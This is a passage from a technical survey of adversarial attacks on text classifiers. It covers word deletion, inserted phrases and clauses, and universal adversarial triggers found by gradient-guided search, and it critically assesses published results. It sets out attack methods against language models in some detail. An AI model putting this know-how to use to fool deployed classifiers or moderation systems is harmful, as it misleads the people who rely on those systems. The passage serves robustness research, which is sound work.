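| The story never drags. | The story drags. | Positive becomes negative |
| This is not a good film. | This is a good film. | Negative becomes positive |

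Human ratings confirm the difference. In *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) scored the sentiment of 3,207 words and phrases from −1 to 1 by showing people four at a time and asking which was the most positive and which the most negative. People could not reliably notice differences in score below about 0.07.

Adverbs of degree, such as "very" and "fairly", changed the score of a positive word by 0.20 on average, and in 35% of cases the change was too small to notice. "Not" lowered the score of positive words by 0.96 on average. "Good" scored 0.56 and "never good" −0.54, so deleting "never" moves the phrase across more than half the scale. Some adverbs of degree act more like negations. "Less" lowered the scores of positive words by 0.84, almost as much as a negation. "Too" also lowered them consistently, and deleting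 it from "too clever" turns a complaint into praise.

Even these ratings can mislead, because they cover short phrases. "Never better" scored 0.67 and "better" 0.49, which makes "never" look safe to delete. But deleting it from "the cast has never been better" turns praise into a complaint.

Requiring a high score makes the rule more likely to delete adverbs that change a review's meaning. Suppose a classifier is 90% sure that "This is not a good film" is negative and 90% sure that "This is a good film" is positive. By Samanta and Mehta's formula, "not" scores 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80. If deleting "very" from "The plot is very slow" lowers the probability of the negative label from 0.90 to 0.88, "very" scores 0.02. The rule would keep "very", which is harmless to delete, and delete "not", which reverses the review's meaning and so doesn't produce an adversarial example. The rule works as intended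 only when a classifier gives an adverb of emphasis too much weight, for instance because "very" was more common in the positive training reviews.

Whether "not" counts as an adverb depends on the software that labels the parts of speech. Universal Dependencies' *PART*, a page of guidelines for one labelling scheme, classes "not" as a particle and notes that the Penn Treebank scheme tags it as an adverb. *Negation* (2024), a handbook chapter, reports that some linguists consider "not" an adverb like "never", "barely" and "hardly". Treating "not" as a particle would exempt it from the rule, but not the other three words. An attacker could also exempt a hand-written list of negations, such as "no", "not", "never" and "hardly", which *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), a survey, includes in its list. This would prevent the worst reversals but miss cases like "too clever".

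Samanta and Mehta's own examples show that deletions can go wrong. In one positive review, "made for an interesting 2 hours" became the ungrammatical "made for an 2 hours", although the adverb rule should have left the adjective in place. In a negative review, their reimplementation of the attack by Liang and colleagues dropped "never" from "are never elevated into a meaningful whole". Samanta and Mehta measured deletion only in combination with other edits, so the adverb rule's separate contribution is unknown.

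### Deleting inessential modifiers

Liang and colleagues choose deletions by hand. They look only inside hot sample phrases, the phrases with high gradients in the text under attack, and remove only supplementary words, such as inessential adjectives or adverbs. A person can see that "not" is essential, so this rule avoids the reversals above, but it takes some human effort for every text.

In the encyclopedia entry on *Edward & Mrs. Simpson*, removing "British" from the hot phrase "seven-part British television series" lowered the network's confidence in the label "film" from 95.5% to 60.5% but did not change the label. "Television" had more influence, but it is harder to call inessential in an entry about a television series. Removing "British" lowered confidence more than replacing its letters with spaces did, perhaps because the network reads characters and deletion also moves everything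 after the word eight places to the left.

In a second case, deletion did change the label. The text came from MPQA, a collection of 10,606 short texts labelled objective or subjective. It listed political aims, beginning with "promotion of world security", and "promotion" was a hot phrase for the objective class. A word-level convolutional network classified the text as objective with 87.8% confidence. After Liang and colleagues removed the whole first item, the network classified it as subjective with 69.3% confidence. The list still reads naturally, but the deletion removed one of the aims, not just an inessential modifier.

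The two deletions were about equally strong. Removing "British" lowered the original label's log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), from 3.1 to 0.4, a fall of 2.6. Removing the phrase containing "promotion" lowered them from 2.0 to −0.8, a fall of 2.8. The main difference was that the second network was less confident to begin with. Liang and colleagues expect deletion to reduce confidence more often than it changes a label. In 26 attacks on encyclopedia entries, they used a deletion 15 times but relied on deletion alone only once, on an entry with an initial confidence of 84.6%, compared with an average of 98.1% across the attacks.

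### Searching for the smallest deletion

Li and colleagues looked for the fewest words an attacker would have to delete to fool a classifier if meaning didn't matter. Trying every combination is impractical in a long text, since a 120-word review has 280,840 sets of three words alone. They instead used reinforcement learning to train a second model to find small sets by trial and error.

This second model goes through the review and decides for each word whether to remove it. The reward is 1 divided by the number of words removed if the classifier's label changes, and zero otherwise. A penalty for each switch between keeping and removing within a sentence encourages the model to remove whole phrases instead of scattered words.

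Li and colleagues used about 870,000 TripAdvisor hotel reviews in which guests had rated service, location, rooms and value from one to five stars. For each aspect, they selected the 50,000 reviews in which its rating differed most from the other aspects' ratings. The deletion model learned to remove phrases that express an opinion about that aspect. Changing the label took more deletions when the classifier was a bidirectional LSTM than when it was a memory network, a design that learns which words and sentences to focus on. With the LSTM, the deletion model also sometimes removed passages about other aspects.

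Li and colleagues give sample reviews but not the average number of deleted words, so the study doesn't show how small the smallest deletion usually is. The classifiers were weak. The LSTM chose the right number of stars for 30% of reviews on rooms and 51% on location. With five possible labels, a change from three stars to four counts as a success, which is much easier than turning a negative review positive. Since the reward doesn't penalize changes in meaning, the method mostly finds the words that justify the rating, which suited Li and colleagues' aim of explaining the classifier.

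An attacker with access to gradients can skip the second model and delete the highest-ranked words first. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) tested this on a bidirectional LSTM by removing up to three words from sentences of at least ten words. Ranking words by input × gradient takes less computation than ranking them by occlusion scores, but deleting them in that order had 66% of the effect on accuracy.

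### Deleting by part of speech

*Evaluating Text Classification Robustness to Part-of-Speech Adversarial Examples* (2024) deletes a fixed share of each review, chosen by part of speech. The attack needs no gradients. It scores only the 100 most promising versions of a review, and it puts placeholder tokens where the deleted words were. The target was a convolutional network, and the table gives its accuracy:

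| Reviews | No deletion | 1% deleted | 5% deleted | 10% deleted | 15% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 97% | 54% | 73% | 62% | 61% |
| Amazon | 91% | 85% | 70% | 58% | 43% |
| Yelp | 92% | 81% | 55% | 18% | 15% |

On Amazon and Yelp, deleting more words reduced accuracy more. On IMDB, the smallest share, 1%, had the largest effect. That is about two words in an average review, and removing nouns, verbs and adjectives at that rate cut accuracy from 97% to 54%. The study concludes that which words are deleted matters more than how many. The limited search is another possible explanation. A 215-word review has at most about 23,000 pairs of words, so 100 well-chosen versions may well include a good pair. At 15%, or 32 words, there are far too many combinations to search, and 100 versions may miss the best ones.

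These effects are much larger than those Pham and colleagues found for single deletions, but they do not measure successful attacks. Adjectives carry much of the opinion in a review, so some shortened reviews may no longer express the original sentiment. The network may also have reacted to the placeholders, which a real review would not contain. On IMDB, deleting verbs, adjectives and nouns together was the most effective overall, but Samanta and Mehta's rule forbids deleting any of the three.

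### Deleting the least influential words

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) tests the effect of removing words the classifier ignores, which an attacker might hope a reader can also do without. Its method, input reduction, scores each word by input × gradient, deletes the word with the lowest score and repeats this for as long as the prediction stays the same. To find the shortest possible text, it also tracks several partly reduced versions at once and considers up to five low-scoring words for deletion at each step.

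Feng and colleagues used three tasks outside sentiment: answering questions about a passage, answering questions about a picture, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The inputs shrank to averages of 2.3, 2.3 and 1.5 words, respectively. In one case, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" became "did". The model gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 78% to 91%. People who saw the reduced questions about passages scored 32 out of 100 for accuracy, compared with 81 for the full questions. Feng and colleagues report similar results for IMDB reviews but give no figures.

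They attribute this to training, which never teaches a model to assign low confidence to fragments. When they trained the models further to be less confident on reduced inputs, the shortest reduced questions about passages grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and accuracy on unreduced questions did not fall.

A reduced input is close to the reverse of an adversarial example, since the person's judgement changes and the model's does not. It also shows that a word with a low influence score is not always safe to delete. In "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the gradient ranked "Broncos" lowest, although the passage described two teams and the question made no sense without the name. Rankings also changed abruptly during reduction, which is a further reason to rank the words again after each deletion. In another question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least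 important after one other word was deleted.

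## Inserting phrases that seem to add nothing

Unlike deletion, insertion can add evidence for the wrong label. It also leaves every original word in place, including any complaint or compliment. The difficulty is finding new words that influence the classifier without changing the reader's judgement. Liang and colleagues looked for a solution in natural-language watermarking, which hides an ownership mark in a text by rewording it slightly.

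### Hiding a mark in a text

A watermark is a string of bits that the owner of a text can read back with a secret key. Gupta, Pieprzyk and Wang (2006), in *An Attack-localizing Watermarking Scheme for Natural Language Documents*, store the bits in the number of words per sentence. "This is not so difficult to understand" has seven words, or 0111 in binary, so its last two digits are 11. If the watermark bits there should be 10, they change the sentence to "Understanding this is not so difficult", which has six words, or 0110. They can also change the count by adding an optional word, turning "cutting up trees" into "cutting up the trees". Both edits change the number a word-counting program gets while keeping the message the same for a human reader.

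Mikhail Atallah, Victor Raskin and colleagues at Purdue University presented an earlier scheme in 2001. It changes the grammatical structure of sentences and can also insert semantically empty phrases, which do not affect the text's meaning. Jampana, in *Semantic Watermarking of Plain Text*, gives "generally speaking", "basically" and "it seems that" as examples. Gupta and colleagues mention "usually" and "generally".

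Each of these phrases adds some meaning. "The acting is good" is unqualified praise, "generally speaking, the acting is good" allows for exceptions, and "it seems that the acting is good" expresses uncertainty. Raskin acknowledged the problem in Purdue News' *Purdue team develops watermark to protect electronic documents* (2001), explaining that an image has many redundant pixels, but in a text "every word means something".

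Another way to add words is through presuppositions, which are information that a sentence takes for granted instead of stating. For example, "the director has stopped making comedies" presupposes that the director used to make them. Vybornova and Macq (2007), in *A method of text watermarking using presuppositions*, store one bit per sentence by writing it with or without a presupposition. They argue that this preserves the meaning as long as the relations between the people and things in the sentence stay the same. An attacker could put opinion words in a presupposition. "Fans of the director's wonderful debut will find this sequel dull" is a negative review of the sequel, but it contains "wonderful" because it presupposes that the debut was good.

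A third option is to add facts. *Natural Language Watermarking and Tamperproofing* (Atallah, Raskin and colleagues, 2002) lets the meaning of a single sentence change substantially, provided that the text as a whole keeps its meaning. The method can copy information from one sentence into another or add a fact from a database. *Natural Language Watermarking* (Topkara, Taskiran and Delp) illustrates the copying with a news story that describes the chess player Bobby Fischer as an American citizen. The next sentence begins "He is being detained in Japan", which the edit changes to "He, an American citizen, is being detained in Japan".

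The addition tells the reader nothing new, but it comes so soon after the words it repeats that the repetition is easy to notice. A new fact would read more naturally, but it would add information. The same trade-off applies to insertions in reviews. Topkara and colleagues note that no objective assessments of how people perceive watermarked text were available when they wrote. Liang and colleagues could therefore take a list of possible edits from watermarking, but little evidence that readers overlook them.

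An attacker also has less freedom than someone adding a watermark, who can use any harmless phrase that produces the right bits. The attacker needs words that the classifier associates with the wrong label, and in a sentiment classifier those are mostly opinion words such as "great" and "boring". Because these words carry sentiment, the attacker has to find a context in which they don't change the opinion the text expresses.

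### Building a clause around hot phrases

In Liang and colleagues' attack, the attacker first chooses a target class, the wrong label that the classifier should be fooled into giving. A sentiment classifier with two labels has only one wrong label for each text, but their encyclopedia classifier has 14 classes, so the attacker can choose any of the other 13. The attacker then inserts hot training phrases of the target class beside a hot sample phrase in the text under attack. This should raise the network's confidence in the target class and, ideally, lower its confidence in the original one.

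The position may help with the second aim because, in a convolutional network, words inserted beside or inside a hot sample phrase break up some of the windows that supported the original label.

A single hot phrase is sometimes enough. Several loose ones would make the text hard to read, so Liang and colleagues build them into a clause or a sentence. They prefer a true fact that the text can do without, and if they can't find a suitable one, they invent it. Three encyclopedia entries show the options:

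| Entry | Insertion | Hot training phrases used | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda Securities Exchange | One adjective | historic | Company, 99.7% | Building, 88.6% |
| *Hot Issue*, a pop record | A true fact about the record company | company, founded, entertainment | Album, 99.9% | Company, 94.0% |
| APM 20 Lionceau, a light aircraft | An invented film appearance | romantic, movie, directed by, American | Means of transportation, 99.9% | Film, 90.2% |

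For the pop record, Liang and colleagues searched the web for the name of the record company, YG Entertainment, together with hot training phrases for companies. They found on Wikipedia that it is an entertainment company founded in 1996 in Seoul, and inserted this directly after the company's name, where readers often find such details. The addition is true and relevant, and the entry is still plainly about a record. It is dispensable but not semantically empty, since it gives the reader new information.

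The adjective is less innocent than it looks. The entry says that the exchange dates from 1997, which makes "historic" an odd description.

They invented an appearance for the aircraft in an American romantic movie directed by Cameron Crowe. They require invented facts to be believable and rule out any that evidence on the internet could disprove. A reader would still classify the entry under means of transportation, so it meets the condition for an adversarial example. But the entry now contains a false statement, so the edit fails the stricter standard of Jin and colleagues, who also require the text to keep its meaning.

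Invented facts are easier to use in reviews than in encyclopedia entries, because reviews contain many personal statements that nobody can check. For example, "My brother thought it was brilliant" could appear in almost any negative film review. However, a reader might give some weight to the brother's opinion.

Insertion was the most common edit in Liang and colleagues' 26 attacks on encyclopedia entries. They used it in 24, with an average of 2.5 hot training phrases per attack over all 26. Insertion alone changed the label in six cases, and deletion alone did so in one. The method is slow because a person has to find or write each fact, and each adversarial example took about 15 minutes.

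### A boring summer and an awesome design

Liang and colleagues also fooled a word-level convolutional network on two reviews by insertion alone. The first, from the MR collection, praises *Spider-Man* as better than any of the previous summer's blockbusters. The network classified it as positive with 97.8% confidence. They then inserted "boring", a hot training phrase for negative reviews, so that the sentence refers to blockbusters "we had to endure last boring summer". The network classified the new 43-word version as negative with 90.2% confidence.

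The second review, from the CR collection of product reviews, complains that a music player comes without accessories and that its moving parts make it easy to damage at the gym. The reviewer therefore considers it a product for more casual listeners. Liang and colleagues added a clause saying that these listeners "might think the design is awesome and amazing". Both adjectives are hot training phrases for positive reviews. The clause changed the network's label from negative, with 99.7% confidence, to positive, with 87.3% confidence.

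These are large effects. The log-odds of the original label fell by 6.0 in the first review and by 7.7 in the second. The two deletions that Liang and colleagues illustrate lowered the log-odds by less than 3, too little to have changed the label of either review.

Whether the insertions are empty depends on what has to stay the same. "Boring" adds that last summer was dull, so it isn't semantically empty in the watermarking sense, but it doesn't change the verdict on *Spider-Man*. The word works much like a presupposition, since the dull summer is taken for granted and the sentence asserts only that the film is better than its predecessors. The original phrase "had to endure" already suggested that those films were poor. Readers who think "boring" describes them too might find the compliment slightly smaller, because dull competitors are easier to beat. But the reviewer goes on to promise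 "a good time", and nobody is likely to read the review as negative. The insertion is weaker stylistically, as most people wouldn't write "last boring summer".

The clause about the music player changes the review's meaning more, because it describes the product itself and adds an opinion that the original review did not contain. Most readers would probably still call the review negative, since all the complaints remain and the added praise is only that other people might like the design. But that is still new information about the product, so the clause is closer to an invented fact than to an empty phrase.

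Both edited reviews therefore qualify as adversarial examples if people only have to give them the same label as before, but not if the meaning has to stay exactly the same. They are also hand-picked, so they show that such insertions can work but not how often. A useful control would insert a neutral word in the same place, as in "last long summer". If the classifier still labelled the review positive, the opinion word would be responsible for the change rather than the disruption to the sentence.

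### An adverb before an adjective

Samanta and Mehta automate insertion by limiting it to single adverbs. When their program reaches a word that it doesn't delete, it collects synonyms, misspellings that are also real words, and keywords typical of the film's genre. It picks the candidate that contributes least to the current label. If the original word is an adjective and the candidate is an adverb, the program inserts the adverb directly before the adjective. Otherwise it tries to replace the original word.

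The choice of candidate uses the same gradient as the influence score. Their classifier takes word counts as input, so even a word that doesn't occur in the review has a derivative. Inserting the word once raises its count by 1, and the estimated change in the loss is

1 × ∇J = −C

where C is the word's contribution, defined as −∇J. If a candidate has a contribution of −0.3, inserting it should raise the loss by about 0.3. The candidate with the lowest contribution is therefore the one that should harm the classifier most.

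Attacking a classifier that uses embeddings takes an extra step, because a position without a word has no gradient. An attacker could insert a placeholder with a zero vector, compute the gradient ∇J there, and estimate the effect of a word with embedding e as e·∇J.

The rule probably applies to few words. Synonyms of an adjective are normally adjectives, so an adverb has to enter the pool as a misspelling or a genre keyword. In one of Samanta and Mehta's examples, a negative review says that a comedy's separate stories "are never elevated into a meaningful whole", and the program inserted "greatly" before "meaningful". The word sounds like emphasis, but after "never" it softens the criticism, because the edited sentence denies only that the whole is greatly meaningful. The review remains negative. The program also made other changes, including "funny" for "comedy", so the example doesn't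 show how much "greatly" contributed.

Many adverbs are more likely than "greatly" to change a sentence's meaning, and the insertion rule, like the deletion rule, doesn't distinguish words that add emphasis from words that reverse the meaning. If "barely" were in the pool and had the lowest contribution, the program would turn "a funny film" into "a barely funny film". The classifier might then correctly switch to the negative label.

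Samanta and Mehta introduce the idea with an example that has a different problem. They consider "The movie was fair" ambiguous between positive and negative. They argue that adding "extremely" indicates that the movie was poor, so the correct label is negative. If "extremely" has little influence on the classifier, the predicted label may not change, and they call the result an adversarial example.

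By their own account, the insertion changes the meaning for a human reader. The classifier errs by missing that change, whereas an insertion that added nothing would make it err by reacting to a change that doesn't matter. The shortened questions of Feng and colleagues exposed the same failure to register a change in meaning. This is a weakness, but an attacker who wants a complaint to pass as praise would have to rewrite the complaint to exploit it.

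The example also contradicts the algorithm, which selects the candidate that should move the classifier most and keeps editing until the label changes. Nothing in that procedure favors an adverb with little influence. Samanta and Mehta's reading of the sentence is doubtful too, because many people would take "extremely fair" to mean very just, or would find it a strange thing to say about a film's quality.

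### Why one word can outweigh a review

The word-level network that Liang and colleagues attacked follows Kim's design. Its filters cover three to five words, and a step called max pooling keeps only the strongest response of each. "Boring" comes 12 words after "spider-man", so no filter covers both, and none can detect that "boring" doesn't describe the film. A filter could respond differently to "boring summer" and "boring film", but it would have to learn the difference from training reviews, and few film reviews are likely to have called a season boring. In the music-player review, "might" and "awesome" are the first and last words of a six-word span, so even a five-word filter can't connect the hedge with the praise.

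A simplified network shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that it has one filter for praise and one for complaints, and that the log-odds of the positive label are the praise response minus the complaint response:

| Version | Praise | Complaint | Log-odds of positive | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 0.2 | 3.8 | Positive, 97.8% |
| With "boring" | 4.0 | 6.2 | −2.2 | Negative, 90.0% |

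These invented responses reproduce the confidences for the *Spider-Man* review almost exactly. The praise response is as strong as before, but one new window outweighs it. To change the label by deletion, an attacker would have to lower the praise response from 4.0 to below 0.2. That would mean removing every phrase that produces a strong response, probably including "better", "good stuff" and "good time", which would leave little of the original opinion.

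Averaging also ignores what a word describes, but review length matters more. Suppose a classifier scores each word, averages the scores and chooses the positive label if the average is above zero. If the scores of the 42 original words add up to 3.8, inserting one word with a score of −6 brings the total to −2.2 and changes the label. A 215-word review with the same average would total about 19.5, so the attacker would need four such words. With max pooling, the inserted word's effect comes from a single window, so extra length doesn't dilute it.

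Samanta and Mehta's classifier uses only word counts, so its input is the same wherever the adverb is inserted. Placing the adverb before an adjective only makes the sentence more natural for a reader.

LSTMs and BERT process words in context and can in principle learn that "boring" describes "summer". The insertions described here were tested only on convolutional networks, so the results don't show whether LSTMs and BERT do so reliably.

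In a convolutional network with max pooling, the response to an inserted word depends only on the few words around it. An attacker who inserts a sequence at least as long as the widest filter controls an entire window, regardless of the rest of the review. One fixed sequence, or trigger, could therefore plausibly change the label of almost any review.

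## Fixed word sequences that change the label of almost any review

Liang and colleagues chose the inserted word in "last boring summer", and its position, to fool a classifier on one particular review. A trigger is a fixed word sequence that an attacker finds once and then adds unchanged to every review. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) describes the search method that most later work builds on. The search requires white-box access to a classifier, but anybody can then use the trigger without access or skill by pasting three words in front of a review.

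### From one review to a whole dataset

An attacker with a single review looks for added words that make the classifier give it the wrong label, ỹ. Wallace and colleagues look for words that do this on average over all reviews:

t* = argmin_t E_{x∼D} [ J(ỹ, f(t; x)) ]

Here D is the dataset, f is the classifier, (t; x) is the review x with the trigger t in front, and E is the average over reviews. J is the usual loss computed as if the wrong label were correct, so the attacker tries to lower it. With two labels, lowering this loss is equivalent to raising the loss for the correct label.

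Trying every trigger is impractical. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, built a vocabulary of 17,356 words from SST-2, which allows about five trillion three-word sequences. Wallace and colleagues use the gradient to narrow the search:

1. Put "the the the" in front of every review in a batch, for example a batch of positive reviews if the target label is negative.
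2. Compute the gradient of the loss at each of the three positions and average it over the batch.
3. At each position, score every word in the vocabulary by the first-order estimate of how the loss would change if that word replaced the current one, and shortlist the 20 best.
4. Working from left to right, run the classifier on the batch with each shortlisted word in place and keep the word that gives the lowest loss.
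5. Repeat with further batches until the trigger stops improving.

The averaging makes the result universal. Suppose one word is predicted to change the loss by −2.0 on one review and by +1.5 on another, while a second word is predicted to change it by −0.8 and −0.7. The first word is better for attacking the first review alone, but the second is a better choice for a trigger because its average change is −0.75, compared with −0.25 for the first.

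Step 4 is beam search with a beam width of one, meaning it keeps only one partial trigger at each position. Wallace and colleagues found that keeping more partial triggers hardly helped against classifiers, but testing more shortlisted words helped a lot, presumably because the word with the best estimate is often not the most effective one. Random starting points led to triggers with similar losses, so a classifier has many effective triggers.

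### Banning opinion words

An unrestricted search would pick strongly opinionated words. Putting "amazing" in front of a negative review may well change the predicted label, but it also adds praise, so a human reader might be unsure of the label too. Wallace and colleagues therefore excluded every word on a published list of opinion words. They searched for triggers on one part of SST-2 and tested them on another.

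The main target was a bidirectional LSTM. Adding "zoning tapping fiennes" to the start of positive reviews lowered its accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%, and adding "comedy comedy blutarsky" to the start of negative reviews lowered it from 86.6% to 23.6%. The attacks' success rates were therefore about 66% and 73%. Longer triggers are stronger but easier to notice. In the positive-to-negative attack, the best single word lowered accuracy to 46%, and ten words lowered it to 13%.

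A trigger does not have to contain words. Wallace and colleagues also attacked a classifier built on ELMo, which computes each word's embedding from its characters and context. The four characters "u^{b" cut the classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%.

In *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found triggers independently. Their method shifts each trigger word's vector along the gradient and substitutes the nearest real word. On the five-grade version of SST, one word lowered an LSTM's accuracy from 91.6% to 44.6%, and two words lowered it to 28.4%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing. The 91.6% starting accuracy is suspiciously high, because networks of that period usually got only about half of the five-grade test sentences right. Behjati and colleagues don't mention excluding opinion words from the triggers.

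As a control, inserting five randomly chosen words lowered accuracy by only about 5 points, so adding extra words doesn't explain the effect by itself. Position mattered for short triggers. On a collection of news articles, a one-word trigger cut an LSTM's accuracy from 93.4% to 49.7% when placed at the beginning, but only to 88.7% at the end. Position made no difference for ten-word triggers.

### Which classifiers and which reviews

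Li and colleagues used Wallace and colleagues' search to attack three kinds of network. They banned opinion words from the triggers and set negative as the target label. The third kind of network uses self-attention, which BERT also uses to combine information from different words. Each network had either embeddings learned from the labelled reviews or ready-made ones from GloVe, FastText or BERT. The table gives the success rate of three-word triggers, first on SST-2 and then on Yelp.

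| Network | Learned from the reviews | GloVe | FastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53%, 55% | 43%, 81% | 85%, 58% | 43%, 16% |
| Convolutional | 100%, 100% | 100%, 91% | 100%, 100% | 25%, 24% |
| Self-attention | 43%, 15% | 100%, 97% | 100%, 98% | 16%, 10% |

The rates include reviews that the classifier would have mislabelled anyway, so they slightly overstate the triggers' effect.

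The triggers worked nearly as well against convolutional networks on Yelp's long reviews as on single sentences, as expected with max pooling. BERT's output gave the most protection, but the triggers still succeeded 10 to 43% of the time, which is considerable for three fixed words.

Review length matters more for LSTMs. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Attack via Conditional Sampling for Text Classification*, used Wallace and colleagues' method to attack a bidirectional LSTM. The triggers changed the label of 84% of negative and 89% of positive SST-2 sentences, but of only 65% of negative and 58% of positive full-length IMDB reviews, even though the IMDB triggers had nine or ten words and included blatant opinion words such as "heartwarming", "miserable" and "lousy".

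### Readable triggers

A person would notice "zoning tapping fiennes" at once, and a simple program could too. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) calculated that the phrase's words have an average frequency of 14 in SST, compared with 6,700 for words in ordinary reviews.

Song and colleagues searched for triggers that resemble normal English, using a text generator that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase. The attacker adjusts these numbers instead of swapping words, following the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to them to raise that loss. The numbers must stay within a fixed distance of their starting values because the generator produces unnatural text when they move too far. The search starts from 256 lists and selects the phrase with the lowest sum of the classifier's accuracy under attack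 and 0.05 times the loss of GPT-2, which measures how improbable the phrase is under that language model.

The target was a two-layer LSTM that labelled 89.00% of positive and 82.57% of negative SST-2 sentences correctly. The table gives the model's accuracy with each kind of trigger. The last two columns are controls without gradients, for which Song and colleagues kept the most damaging of 256 random candidates.

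| Length and reviews | Natural trigger | Unreadable trigger | Random phrase from the generator | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 words, positive | 43.01% | 18.92% | 54.46% | 49.17% |
| 3 words, negative | 19.96% | 9.10% | 66.78% | 32.79% |
| 8 words, positive | 26.95% | 15.51% | 43.23% | 41.58% |
| 8 words, negative | 8.55% | 2.85% | 39.69% | 20.07% |

The gradient helped in every case, but making triggers readable weakened them. With eight words in front of positive reviews, the natural trigger, "the accident forced the empty windows shut down", reduced accuracy to 26.95%, compared with 15.51% for the unreadable one. The three-word triggers were "but neither the" for positive reviews and "combined energy efficiency" for negative ones. The word-by-word search doesn't always find the best trigger. On positive reviews, its five-word trigger reduced accuracy to 10.67%, lower than its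 eight-word trigger did.

When crowd workers compared the two kinds of trigger without a review attached, they judged the generated one more natural 78% of the time. In a separate test, they rated reviews with a generated trigger as natural 44% of the time, compared with 23% for reviews with an unreadable trigger and 83% for untouched reviews. "Combined energy efficiency", for example, is a normal English phrase but is out of place in front of a film review.

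Song and colleagues argue that naturalness and strength are not inherently opposed. Among their 256 eight-word candidates for negative reviews, the classifier's accuracy had almost no correlation with GPT-2's loss (−0.08). Choosing winners partly by GPT-2's loss raised the accuracy under attack only from 26.84% to 26.95% on positive reviews and from 7.68% to 8.55% on negative ones, while lowering GPT-2's loss by about 2 per token. All these candidates came from the same generator, however. An attacker can choose the more natural of the generator's phrases with almost no loss of strength, but the table shows that confining the search to such phrases weakens the attack considerably.

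Zhang and colleagues found a similar drop in success when they drew candidate phrases from BERT. Their more readable triggers succeeded on 74% of negative and 80% of positive SST-2 sentences, 9 or 10 points below the unreadable ones. Some of the readable triggers contain obvious opinions, such as "absolutely amazing enjoyable", so they may work partly because they give the classifier legitimate evidence of sentiment. For prompt-based language models, *LinkPrompt* (2024) reports triggers that are more successful and more natural than earlier ones, so a better search may recover some of the success lost by making triggers readable.

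### Adverbs taken from triggers

A phrase in front of a review looks out of place even if it is grammatical. In *Model Robustness with Text Classification*, Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2020) use triggers only as a source of words to insert at various places in the review. They search only for triggers made of an adverb and an adjective. For each adjective in a review, they look for a trigger whose adjective has the same polarity and a similar embedding, and insert that trigger's adverb. They reject any adverb to which BERT gives a probability below 0.001 in that position.

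In a review of a navigation device, changing "not beneficial" to "not enormously beneficial" lowered the probability of the negative label from 0.76 to 0.35. This edit softens the criticism, as "greatly" did after "never". In a complaint about recordable CDs, a reviewer asks why nobody sells "trustworthy products anymore". Adding "highly" before "trustworthy" lowered the probability from 0.91 to 0.48, though it barely affects the complaint.

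Such successes were rare. On Amazon reviews of electronics, these insertions lowered a convolutional network's accuracy from 90.1% to 87.2%, and inserting adjectives after adverbs lowered it to 86.2%. Unrestricted triggers changed nearly every label assigned by Li and colleagues' convolutional networks, except those that used BERT's output. The datasets differ, but the gap is so large that the triggers must work mostly because they don't have to fit the surrounding sentence.

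### When the trigger is itself a review

Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, report readable triggers that are stronger than the unreadable ones. They keep Wallace and colleagues' search but accept only common grammatical patterns, such as adverb, adjective, noun. They also change the quantity that the attacker maximises to

classifier loss − 0.00005 × perplexity + 5

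where the classifier loss is that of the correct label. Perplexity is the exponential of a language model's average loss per token, so improbable phrases have a high perplexity. The constant 5 has no effect on which trigger wins. The penalty is also mild: Song and colleagues' natural trigger for positive reviews, with a GPT-2 loss of 6.85, has a perplexity of about 940 and would lose only 0.05. The term therefore excludes only very strange phrases, and the grammatical patterns probably do most of the work.

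Accuracy on positive SST sentences fell from 91% to 4%, and on negative ones from 89% to 12%. But the triggers include "irredeemably disgusting garbage" and "fearlessly captivating vulnerability". Arockiaraj and colleagues describe no ban on opinion words, and their results indicate that there was none:

| Trigger chosen by | Before positive reviews | Accuracy | Before negative reviews | Accuracy |
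|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | bad bad bad | 38% | positive positive | 47% |
| Random sampling | pointless sooooo lifeless | 11% | captivates unforgettable sensual | 20% |
| Wallace and colleagues' search | sucks lifeless lifeless | 9% | vividly thought-provoking captivating | 9% |

Arockiaraj and colleagues call their results directly comparable with the original ones, but the original ban was meant to prevent sequences like "sucks lifeless lifeless". A review that begins "irredeemably disgusting garbage" and then praises the film contradicts itself, and a person could reasonably call it negative, so the 4% does not measure the classifier's errors.

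The table also suggests that the gradient matters mainly when opinion words are banned. Without a ban, the best random trigger here was almost as strong before positive reviews as the one found by gradients, 11% against 9%. In Song and colleagues' experiment, which had a ban, the corresponding figures were 49% and 19%.

Some positive sentences kept their label even with "irredeemably disgusting garbage" added at the beginning. One calls a film "corny, schmaltzy and predictable" but still "kind of heartwarming". Arockiaraj and colleagues suspect that the classifier has learned to give more weight to what follows "but" or "still". If so, it would give less weight to an insult at the beginning.

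### What triggers reveal about learned associations

An edit to one review may exploit a quirk of that review. A trigger works on many, so it must exploit something the classifier has learned in general. A common way to trace this to the training data is pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / (p(word) · p(class)) ]

If half the training reviews are positive, but 90% of the reviews containing a certain word are positive, the ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and the PMI is 0.59. A word spread evenly over the classes has a PMI of zero.

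Wallace and colleagues applied this to other tasks but not to sentiment. In a dataset of sentence pairs, where the task is to predict whether the second sentence follows from the first, "nobody" had the highest PMI with the label "contradiction". Adding it to the start of the second sentence made one model predict a contradiction for 99.4% of the pairs in which that sentence had originally followed from the first. The word had become a shortcut that let the model predict the label without using the first sentence.

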